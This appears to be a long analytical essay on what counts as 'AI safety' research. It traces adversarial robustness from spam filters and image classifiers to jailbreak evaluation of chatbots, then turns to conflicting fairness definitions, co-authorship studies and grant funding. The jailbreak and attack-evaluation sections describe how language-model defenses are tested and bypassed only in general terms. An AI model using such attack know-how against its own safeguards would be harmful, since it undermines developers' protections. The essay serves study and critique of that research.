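Distribution shift can cause errors without an attacker. Suppose a clinic replaces an instrument, and the second input is now 0.8 higher for every patient. The example becomes (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), its score again falls to −0.1, and the model starts giving wrong answers. This change is four times the attacker's limit of 0.2, so a model trained to resist changes within that limit would have no particular protection against it.

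Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing that an input resembles nothing in the training data, so that the system can call a person or decline to answer. Given the input (9, −4, 30), the example model produces a score of 52, far above its usual range, where a warning would be useful instead. A model could resist every small change and still do badly at both tasks.

The word "robustness" often covers several different problems. Juric and colleagues searched separately for papers on attacks and on distribution shift but filed both under robustness. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, define robustness research as work on systems that seem to perform well in general but fail in certain circumstances, whether or not somebody causes the failure. This grouping is sensible for a survey, but it makes it easy to mistake progress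 against small, deliberate changes for progress against unexpected conditions of every kind.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

Statisticians had studied robustness to accidental failures, but spam filters also had to withstand deliberate attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on attacks against learned classifiers to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they started putting their text inside images. Filter designers responded with software that could read this text, and spammers then covered the images with noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep spam bots out. Researchers could see how real spammers, who had money at stake, responded to each new defense.

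The work on images began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change often fooled a second network trained on different data. The abstract presents this as a counterintuitive property of neural networks and does not mention danger or attackers.

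A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures of handwritten digits. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but they gave at least as much attention to ordinary digits, where this kind of training had cut the error rate from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. They described the technique as a regularizer, a method that helps a model do well on new data by discouraging it from fitting its training data too closely.

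By 2017 the stated reason for this research was security. Mądry and colleagues opened their paper with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. In four years the motive had moved from curiosity to accuracy to security, though researchers still studied much the same small changes to pictures. But earlier defenses had mostly targeted particular attacks, while Mądry and colleagues aimed for a guarantee against every change in a stated set. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified 46 percent of small color photographs and more than 89 percent of digits.

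Biggio and Roli complained that newcomers dated the field to 2014 and were rediscovering phenomena that security researchers already knew. Their complaint is useful background for the map of research that Toner and Acharya published five years later at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map groups scientific papers into clusters based on which ones cite each other. Toner and Acharya started with 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained words from a list of safety terms. They left "distributional shift" off the list because researchers use the term throughout machine learning. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters, with 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

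| Robustness cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden triggers | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

About two-fifths of the papers in the eight clusters were thus about robustness, and most of those dealt with adversarial examples. The two most cited were by Szegedy and colleagues, who had called their finding intriguing, and by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had called their training method a regularizer. Both papers had become foundational in a report on AI safety, though only their label had changed.

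The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and grew rapidly from around 2017. That timeline fits research on deep networks, but researchers had been holding workshops on attacks against machine learning since 2007. The map groups papers by citations, so if the newcomers seldom cited the earlier spam research, as Biggio and Roli suggest, that work would have landed in other clusters. Toner and Acharya also chose clusters partly by reading the titles of papers from the previous five years. They called their analysis exploratory, and CSET has since redrawn the map, so the clusters no longer exist in that form.

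### Who would bother with an invisible change?

The best-known criticism of the image research came from within the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow wrote with four other researchers, found that well over fifty recent papers on defenses shared the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers justified the work on security grounds, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to obey such rules, but they could not find a compelling example.

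The main example in robustness papers is a stop sign that someone subtly alters to make self-driving cars crash. Making such a sign takes skill, and it may fail from a different angle or in different light. Knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable. Signs also blow down in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a car's designers have to deal with missing and misleading signs anyway. In other scenarios in the literature, the attacker also had easier options.

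| Scenario in the literature | What an attacker would more likely do |
|---|---|
| Small changes to existing malware | Rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working |
| A license plate that a traffic camera misreads | Obscure the plate |
| Glasses that fool a face scanner at a guarded door | Wear a disguise that also fools the guard |
| A check that a machine reads as a larger sum | Forge a check in the usual way |

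Gilmer and colleagues also described an attack in which somebody submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. If a content filter misses 2 percent of forbidden images, this takes about 50 tries on average. Many defenses against small changes to pictures raised the error rate on unaltered ones. A defense that raised it from 2 to 5 percent would make the filter easier to beat this way, cutting the average to about 20 tries.

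Gilmer and colleagues then tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had built, which nobody had yet broken using the small changes it was designed to resist. They altered only the background and left the digit legible, but didn't try to keep the changes small. The classifier got every altered picture wrong. Even a line drawn at random across the picture fooled it, after a median of six tries. Goodfellow had helped set up the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to more realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the best solutions directly optimized the toy measure and did not seem to carry over.

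This experiment undermines the inference from "robust to changes of this size" to "secure," but it doesn't show that the defense was a fraud. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that an attack outside the conditions a defense was designed for reveals something about the defense's usefulness but does not break it.

The paper records one point on which Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors. He argued that an ordinary test set doesn't resemble real use either, and that for security, how rare a model's errors are matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A sensible designer would weight accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.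 Few papers on defenses offered any such estimate.

Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers either model a realistic threat or present their work as a contribution to core machine learning. The second option would remove the security label but let the research continue. They did not object to studying small changes for scientific reasons, and they exempted the older work on spam and malware from their criticism.

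Others reached similar conclusions. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, found that almost no papers compared the economics of adversarial attacks with those of other attacks, and judged most of the security claims invalid for that reason. *Ares* (2022) cites interviews in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but considered the subject "futuristic." Mangal and colleagues, who defend the research, concede that companies still deploy vulnerable models and have not widely adopted defenses that come with proofs.

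### Robustness as a test of the worst case

The strongest defense of the research applies even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing this, so testing could hardly distinguish the system from one that never fails. But Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable adversary searches for a failure and cannot find one, that is strong evidence that accidents will not cause one either. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly argues for treating resistance to attack as a simpler stand-in for worst-case behavior. On this view, resistance to a doctored stop sign matters even if nobody wants to doctor one, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has much financial reason to.

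This is a good reason to call the research safety research, and it would apply to aircraft as much as to classifiers. A large limitation is that the evidence is strong only for accidents that resemble the allowed attacks, because the adversary searches only the set S. If S contains changes of up to 8/255 of a pixel's range, a common choice, then a fruitless search is some evidence that the classifier can handle faint noise, but no evidence that it can recognize a sign lying in a ditch.

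Carlini and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic threats, but that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail on realistic threats too. Mangal and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical. So failing the test is informative, even though passing it is only weak evidence of safety. This argument is plausible for a model on its own but less plausible for a whole system, since a car that handles missing signs safely might also stay safe when noise fools its sign detector.

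Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that it is a "relatively unexplored question" whether a robust model makes the larger system safe. They point to some formal analyses of machines that steer by camera, in which a more robust vision model made the whole machine provably safer. Studies like these are the kind of evidence needed to justify the safety label, because they connect a model's score on altered pictures to the safety of a machine that could hurt people. A higher score on a standard set of photographs does not show that any such machine is safer.

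They also defend certification, in which a program proves that no allowed change can alter the model's answer for a given input. By 2018 other researchers had broken at least 18 published defenses, usually because the original tests had used attacks that were too weak. A proof would still hold against stronger attacks that make only allowed changes. But an exact check is NP-complete, so it can become impractical as networks grow, and the faster methods sometimes fail to certify inputs that are in fact robust. A certificate also covers only the changes in S and doesn't show whether those changes matter.

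### What carried over to language models

Chatbots met many of the conditions that Gilmer and colleagues had looked for and not found. They are real products, people have obvious motives for getting them to misbehave, and some of that misbehavior could be dangerous. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) extended the two older reasons for studying robustness, real attackers and worst-case behavior, to language models that developers had trained to be helpful and harmless.

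Chatbots did not give researchers a reason to study small changes to the input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The right label for a picture depends on what the picture shows. A network that labels a cat as guacamole has made a mistake, but the label is correct if the attacker has replaced the cat with a bowl of guacamole. Researchers therefore limited the size of the change so that the right label stayed the same. With a chatbot, developers want certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, never to appear, whatever the user types. A limit on the change then has no purpose, and researchers almost always allow the attacker to enter any text.

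The shift from image classifiers to chatbots made it harder to tell whether an attack had succeeded. A computer can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Such judges have sometimes counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer was harmless. A defense that works much like the judge can also get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

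The definition of a successful attack had come to include harm, which it never did for images, and it became less precise as a result. Rando and colleagues, who include Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 guidelines, argue that the field's problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate. They note that even robustness to small changes in images remained largely unsolved after a decade of work, and warn that another decade may also leave the field's problems largely unsolved.

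Rando and colleagues also set out three opposing views: that the field has moved from toy problems to real security, that stopping a model from ever producing certain outputs may be easier than classifying every image correctly, and that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that the average case may have improved but say that the worst case has barely improved. The worst case is what counts if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but a better average is real progress against a stream of minor abuses.

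Defenses developed for image models have mostly not transferred to the safety of language models, but the lessons about testing transfer much better. Methods that detected altered pictures by looking at a network's internal activity seemed promising until new attacks defeated them, and researchers have already found weaknesses in similar methods for language models. Carlini and colleagues had insisted that anyone proposing a defense should test it against attacks designed specifically to defeat it, because withstanding older attacks proves little. Rando and colleagues report that developers of several language-model defenses also overestimated how well their defenses worked. The image research is valuable to safety partly as a record of how researchers misjudged their own work.

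### A border between pictures and text

Silva and Oduro classify attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research and attacks on large language models and agents as safety research, which splits this history between the two categories. The rule follows from their narrow definition and is meant to keep general improvements in reliability from being counted as safety. Toner and Acharya, writing four years earlier, did not make this distinction.

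The difference that Rando and colleagues describe partly supports the line. Work on language models usually has different goals, attacks and measures of success from the image work, so a classification that separates the two reflects a change in the research as well as its vocabulary. The line also sensibly excludes papers like *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a work of mathematical theory that defines its subject by the distance between two inputs. Toner and Acharya's method would probably have labeled such a paper AI safety along with the rest of its cluster.

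But the rule refers to the type of model, which is only a rough guide to the danger. A vision system that fails to see a truck can kill the driver, as happened in the 2016 Tesla crash. An attack that makes a large language model misjudge a film review hurts nobody, yet a paper about it could count as safety. The rule doesn't cover some systems, such as speech recognizers, which attackers can cause to detect a command that no person would hear. Hendrycks and colleagues included robustness in their 2021 agenda because an agent can exploit the mistakes of the network that scores it, and that reason applies equally when the network is a narrow vision model.

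Few of the adversarial robustness papers that Silva and Oduro classify as safety research say in the abstract who might get hurt. Only 7 percent, or about nine of 127, mention harm to people or social groups there. The figure is low partly because Silva and Oduro did not count references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, the dangers that narrow safety research is mostly about.

The line is a defensible shortcut for sorting 69,290 abstracts, but it isn't a principled distinction. Most image papers that measure only wrong labels probably fall on the right side of it. A better rule would classify a paper by whether the failure it measures could injure someone in the system where the model is used. Under that rule, a study showing that a more robust camera model prevents collisions would be safety research, but a study of a chatbot's spelling mistakes under attack would not. Applying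 the rule would require reading the experiments, since an abstract can mention self-driving cars even if the paper tests nothing related to driving.

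## Fairness inside and outside the safety label

Unlike most papers on altered pictures, which don't mention anyone who could get hurt, fairness research is about harm to people. People who define AI safety still disagree about whether it belongs under that label. ETO counts work on unwanted bias as safety research. Silva and Oduro classify papers on social bias in language models as AI ethics, unless a paper studies the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Wang found a similar split in official documents.

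ETO's definition treats unfairness as a malfunction that an engineer could measure and repair. That works in some cases, but people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is fair, because fairness has several reasonable definitions and one system usually cannot meet them all.

### Three definitions that conflict

Suppose a lender refuses loans to applicants who a model predicts will default. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. A miss is an applicant who gets a loan and defaults.

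*Demographic parity* requires the lender to refuse the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* require both the false-positive rate (the share of good payers the lender refuses) and the miss rate (the share of defaulters it approves) to match across groups. *Equal precision* requires that the same share of refused people in each group would have defaulted.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. The base rate, the share who would default, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The model has 80 percent precision and a 20 percent miss rate in both groups.

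| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Refused | 500 | 200 |
| Refused correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Refused wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The model is four times as likely to reject a good payer in group A as one in group B. It also fails demographic parity, since it rejects half of one group and a fifth of the other.

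These results follow from arithmetic, whatever kind of model the lender uses. If *b* is a group's base rate, *m* the miss rate and *v* the precision, then

false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

At a precision of 80 percent, the lender wrongly refuses one person for every four it refuses correctly, so (1 − v)/v is 1/4. Multiplying this by 0.8, the share of defaulters the lender catches, gives 0.2 for both groups. The remaining factor, the number of defaulters per good payer, is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so the false-positive rates must be 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B.

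The lender can remove one inequality only by creating another. If it raises group B's false-positive rate to 20 percent and keeps the miss rate the same, it wrongly refuses 160 people there, and precision falls to 50 percent. If it instead lowers group A's false-positive rate to 5 percent and keeps precision at 80 percent, it can refuse only 125 people in group A, and it misses 400 of the 500 defaulters. Refusing a fifth of each group would satisfy demographic parity, but the lender would then miss at least 300 defaulters in group A.

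All three definitions could hold at once if the groups had equal base rates. With unequal base rates, a model that never refused a good payer could still have equal error rates and equal precision, but it would fail demographic parity unless its miss rates differed between the groups. Real models make mistakes, and real groups often have different base rates, sometimes because of earlier discrimination. For example, if lenders used to charge group A higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted.

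Which inequality matters most depends on what the prediction is for. A lender cares about precision, while an applicant who would have repaid cares about the false-positive rate. If a hospital uses a similar model to choose patients for extra care, a false positive wastes some staff time, but a false negative leaves a sick person without help. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarizes a paper in which Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned designers against relying on mathematical definitions without considering the society around a system. They recommended paying more attention to the process people use to settle such questions.

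ETO usually excludes arguments about what fairness is from its count, but people would have to settle one of those arguments before they could tell whether the lender's model had malfunctioned.

### Bias as one item in a safety report

AI companies now test for bias as part of safety. One of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, which covers harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and "bias and integrity". The last covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about people. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports in a single sentence that the models perform much like earlier ones on prompts about usage policy, user wellbeing, or bias and integrity,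 so a reader can't tell from that sentence alone how the models did on bias.

"Bias" also means different things in these tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes even-handedness between political viewpoints as the "lens" through which the company trains and evaluates for bias. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts and acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of it. These are reasonable things to test, but treating two parties' arguments equally well is different from treating two groups of loan applicants equally well. None of these tests compares how often a real decision goes wrong for different groups. A lender could build its product on a model with an excellent BBQ score and still refuse good payers in group A four times as often.

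Even a test of the lender's actual decisions would hide a choice if it produced a single number. The model in the example is right about 800 people in group A and 920 in group B, but its overall accuracy of 86 percent doesn't show the gap. Suppose the lender then equalizes the false-positive rates but makes precision worse. This change would improve a score based on error rates and lower one based on precision, so whoever picks the test decides whose mistakes count. If the result is averaged with scores for child safety and harmful requests, people outside the company are unlikely to notice that there was a decision to dispute.

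A bias score can miss most of a disagreement over how a model should behave, as an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project shows. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed their own. The researchers trained one model on the rules with enough support and another on rules written by Anthropic. The two models performed equally well, and the one with public rules showed slightly less bias on the BBQ benchmark. But the public and Anthropic wanted significantly different rules, which the BBQ score doesn't measure. It also doesn't measure whether keeping only popular rules favors majority views, a question people raised at the workshop.

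Developers can reasonably argue that they can't choose the right definition of fairness in advance, because they don't know whether a customer will use a general-purpose model to screen borrowers, sort patients or write poems. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts this and recommends that developers and their customers focus on gathering information that people can act on once the use is known. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper makes the related argument that safety is not a property of a model. Both arguments support publishing detailed results rather than a single score, and both leave a lender that uses the model responsible for testing its own decisions.

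Companies also treat bias differently when they decide what should stop a release. Their safety frameworks list the test results that oblige them to add safeguards or hold a model back, and the usual triggers concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Nvidia's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes of ordinary use. Companies report fairness results under the safety label, but most of the other frameworks wouldn't require them to act even if a model showed large differences between racial groups.

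### Who writes with whom

Safety and ethics researchers seem to work apart. Roytburg and Miller built a network of co-authors from 6,442 papers in the two fields. They reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community and that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. They concluded that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

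Their results depend on how they assigned people to communities. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed. They then combined each author's papers in the same way. This method classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed.

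A single keyword can therefore change a paper's classification. The Roytburg and Miller safety list includes "explainability", "human feedback" and "validation", while the ethics list includes "transparency", "hate speech" and "AI in healthcare". A fairness paper that mentions validation becomes mixed, and a paper on attacking a hate-speech filter may become mixed just by naming its subject. A study of how chatbots insult minorities, however, would count as pure safety if its abstract used only the language of jailbreaks and red-teaming. The language model that screened the papers also assigned each one a field based on its main topic. Repeating the analysis with those labels would show how much the results depend on the keywords.

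The scoring affects the results about people most. The author network covers only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set, and 2,328 of them (51 percent) are mixed. If these authors had drawn their papers at random from the whole set, at least 59 percent would be mixed. They therefore tend to stick to one vocabulary, but less than talk of a schism suggests. Stray keywords may have made some of them seem to use both vocabularies more than they do.

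The 83.1 percent figure seems to leave these mixed authors out or to assign each of them to a side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own group. The three figures are consistent only if about 47 percent of all links are between safety authors, 36 percent are between ethics authors and 17 percent are across the two groups, which leaves no links to a third group. The separation is still real, because 83.1 percent is well above the roughly 50 percent that random pairing would produce in a network of only these two groups.

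The claim about bridges is weaker. The paper's abstract attributes the connections to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results are for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and it would appear however one divided the authors into two groups.

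Distances between authors are better evidence, although co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors but only 15 percent for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which suggests that ethics is scattered as well as separate.

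Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks as one remedy, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. That might give the two communities something to work on together, but they would still have to agree on which definition of fairness to use.

### Whose harm the abstracts mention

Silva and Oduro looked at what the papers are about instead of who wrote them. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their count, 246 (11.3 percent) mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 3,286 of 4,226 ethics papers (77.8 percent). The safety share rose only from 10.6 percent in 2020–22 to 11.3 percent in 2023–25, while the field grew many times over. By subject, the share ranges from 2 percent for interpretability to 46 percent for auditing, with red-teaming at 22 percent.

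Much of this gap comes from their definitions. AI ethics is by definition research on harm to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics was almost guaranteed. And because mentions of catastrophic risk didn't count, a paper about preventing a chatbot from helping to build a biological weapon could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people. The 11.3 percent figure shows that safety researchers' abstracts rarely name the kind of harm to people that ethics researchers study, not that nine in ten of these researchers are indifferent to people.

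Eight safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a data set. Of the other two, one presents a method for looking inside image generators, which the researchers also used to analyze bias. The other is an essay on controlling advanced AI that draws on Indigenous thought. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both fields, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race. Only three of them describe the racial harm in the language of safety, either alone or together with the language of ethics.

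Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this also results from their rules, which classify most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore rely on three measures that they consider independent of those rules. One of them, the share of safety papers that discuss race, isn't independent, because it depends on which papers count as safety. Under ETO's broad definition, many papers on racial bias would have counted as safety papers.

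The vocabulary of the 254 papers is a better measure, because an abstract's wording doesn't depend on how the paper is categorized. Two language models agreed 96 percent of the time on how to classify the wording. However, the model that coded the vocabulary had been told whether each paper was classed as ethics or safety, which may have influenced its coding. The 254 also exclude any papers on race that the first screen had filed under reliability or general machine learning. And researchers who find discrimination will naturally call it bias or unfairness, the ordinary words for it, so their word choice doesn't show that they think discrimination is safe.

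The place of publication is the most reliable of the three, because no model had to judge it. Three ethics conferences published 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study but 55 percent of those focused on race. The four large machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30 of the 254 papers focused on race. Someone who follows only those four conferences will seldom see research on racial harm, however it is labeled.

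Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. Their data can't establish that, because they measured neither severity nor researchers' reasons, and a division of labor between two fields would produce similar numbers.

But a sensible division of labor doesn't easily explain some of the papers they found. Several studies showed that safety methods (techniques for making language models less toxic, hate speech classifiers, and alignment training) can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. An engineer who installs a filter needs to know that it blocks harmless messages from some people more than others. The researchers framed and published all these studies as ethics. That leaves a gap even under a narrow definition of safety, because a safety measure's side effects are part of how well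 it works.

### Arguments for a wider label

The best-known case for widening the label is *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a task force on AI models. They argued that, with priorities being set so quickly, a purely technical agenda was inadequate for both current and future dangers. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a machine together with the people and institutions around it.

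The lending example supports them, because nobody can say how the model's errors affect people without knowing what the lender does with a prediction and whether a refused applicant can appeal. Some catastrophic risks also can't be judged from the model alone, because a company under pressure to release a product may ignore its own tests. According to Data & Society, a US government advisory committee on AI reached a similar conclusion and recommended that the American AI safety institute treat safety as a broad field.

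Valenzuela and Harding reconstruct an argument from technical AI safety by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose somebody cares about several independent things, but a machine maximizes a score that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually take resources away from everything the score omits, and the results can become arbitrarily bad. This is a standard reason to fear powerful systems with badly chosen goals. Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the argument by letting each omitted item stand for a different person. By the same mathematics, a recommendation system whose score leaves out what some people care about will eventually make those people worse off than before. If so, leaving groups out of the design is a standard AI safety problem.

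The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent, and people at the workshop pointed out that the conclusion may not follow without this assumption. If everyone benefits from clean air, for instance, a system that pursues it for some people also provides it for the rest. The argument therefore shows how exclusion can become dangerous, but not how often it does.

Some people worried about extinction have also supported a wider agenda. Krueger, who traced how the words "safety" and "alignment" changed places, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges past conflict between the two groups, finds considerable overlap in their goals, and suggests research that would extend AI safety to the systems of people and technology in which AI operates.

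### A critique of the label itself

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are much less hopeful about the label. In a 2024 paper they examined seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. They argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any task, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, accuses people in these movements of using the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that, by their reasoning, a company that presents AGI as a safety issue can describe itself as humanity's protector while it sells unsafe products.

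Gebru and Torres's historical argument can explain why some people find certain dangers more vivid than others, but where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. A machine that escaped human control would be dangerous regardless of which ideas had influenced its inventors. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that not everyone working toward AGI holds the views they describe.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated use. An AGI has no stated use, so they argue, in the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that nobody can test it properly for safety. They want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead. Fairness is a good example of the difficulty, because terms such as "false positive" have no meaning until somebody says what decision the system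 is making. Companies can reply that they do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. Those tests give information about those dangers but leave an unknown number of other uses untested.

### The case for keeping catastrophe separate

Two scientists have defended putting catastrophic risk first, in interviews that Silva and Oduro quote critically. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that no other issue will matter once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

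The size of the loss is a good reason to work on preventing extinction, provided that the danger is reasonably likely and research can reduce it. Critics doubt one or both of these conditions. Roytburg and Miller describe the critics' objection as the distraction argument, which holds that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from harms that marginalized people already suffer. Neither side's argument settles which problems should be called safety problems, because a society could give preventing extinction the highest priority and still count discrimination as one, much as medicine covers both heart attacks and broken arms.

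A more practical reason to separate the two kinds of work is that they need different measurements. If a company reports a single safety result, an improvement on BBQ could hide worse results on tests of whether the model helps people make weapons. Separate labels would make that harder. They would also protect fairness, because better resistance to jailbreaks could no longer offset unequal treatment of groups. Roytburg and Miller are also concerned that calls for justice or inclusion can be too general for an engineer to act on. This is sometimes true, but the three definitions above are precise enough to program. Choosing between them is hard, and a new label won't make it easier.

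In an article summarized by Data & Society, AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticizes people who want to regulate future dangers but not existing ones. Khlaaf argues that if institutions can't prevent algorithmic discrimination today, they are poorly prepared to control anything worse. This gives people concerned with catastrophe a reason to care how well companies handle fairness, even if they don't call it safety.

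### Joining on safety's terms

Many ethics researchers want more attention to discrimination, but not through the safety label. In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people applauded the mention of current harms, but that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Chen worried that this could narrow the solutions people consider. A civil rights lawyer might want to ban a system or compensate the people it harmed, while someone asked to make it safe will probably look for a way to fix it.

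Silva and Oduro list the same danger among the possible harms of their own study. They fear that readers will take it as a case for absorbing research on race into safety on safety's existing terms. Judging by their figures, those terms favor automated metrics, which appear in 94 percent of safety papers. About 1 percent of safety papers use data from participants, 0.8 percent study deployed systems and 0.4 percent include an audit. Among the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 21 percent use data from participants, 19 percent study deployed systems and 14 percent include an audit. If researchers on racial harm had to work the way most safety researchers do, they would lose much of the evidence they used to find the harm.

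Staying outside the safety label also has drawbacks. Ethics researchers have gaps in their own work, since only 1.8 percent of ethics papers in the study name Black or African-diaspora communities. They must also compete for space at conferences where safety now gets more papers accepted, and for grants while fairness research faces political pressure.

The terms on which people are included matter. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind held discussions with members of four groups marginalized in the United States and used these to write rules for a language model. Valenzuela and Harding report that the rules differed in important ways from those developers had used, and that participants felt empowered. But people at the workshop questioned how legitimate the process could be when a leading AI company ran it and its researchers wrote the final rules. Participants had a say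 in what the model should do, but the company decided which groups to invite and how to use their answers.

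## How funders and governments attach and remove the label

Funders strongly influence what others call the research they pay for. A foundation files each grant under one of its causes. A government agency publishes a call for proposals, and researchers who want the money describe their plans in the call's terms. These steps leave public records, so a reader can follow a project from the call to the award to the papers and see where the word "safety" is added or dropped.

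### Grants for work on attacks

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker with strong ties to effective altruism, paid several university groups to study adversarial robustness. It gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Mądry to study robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same phrase for a $730,000 grant to support Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. The phrase also appears in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. That grant, of $320,000 for Robin Jia, also covered out-of-distribution generalization (getting models to work on data unlike their training data).

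Mądry and Schmidt co-wrote the 2017 paper that put an attacker inside the training objective. They had given security as the reason for that work, so Open Philanthropy was supporting a known line of research for a reason of its own. It was fairly careful in calling robustness a means to safety. That is a prediction about where the research will lead, and it could be right even if the researchers never think about advanced AI. But the short grant descriptions do not explain how a classifier that resists altered pictures would make a more powerful system safer.

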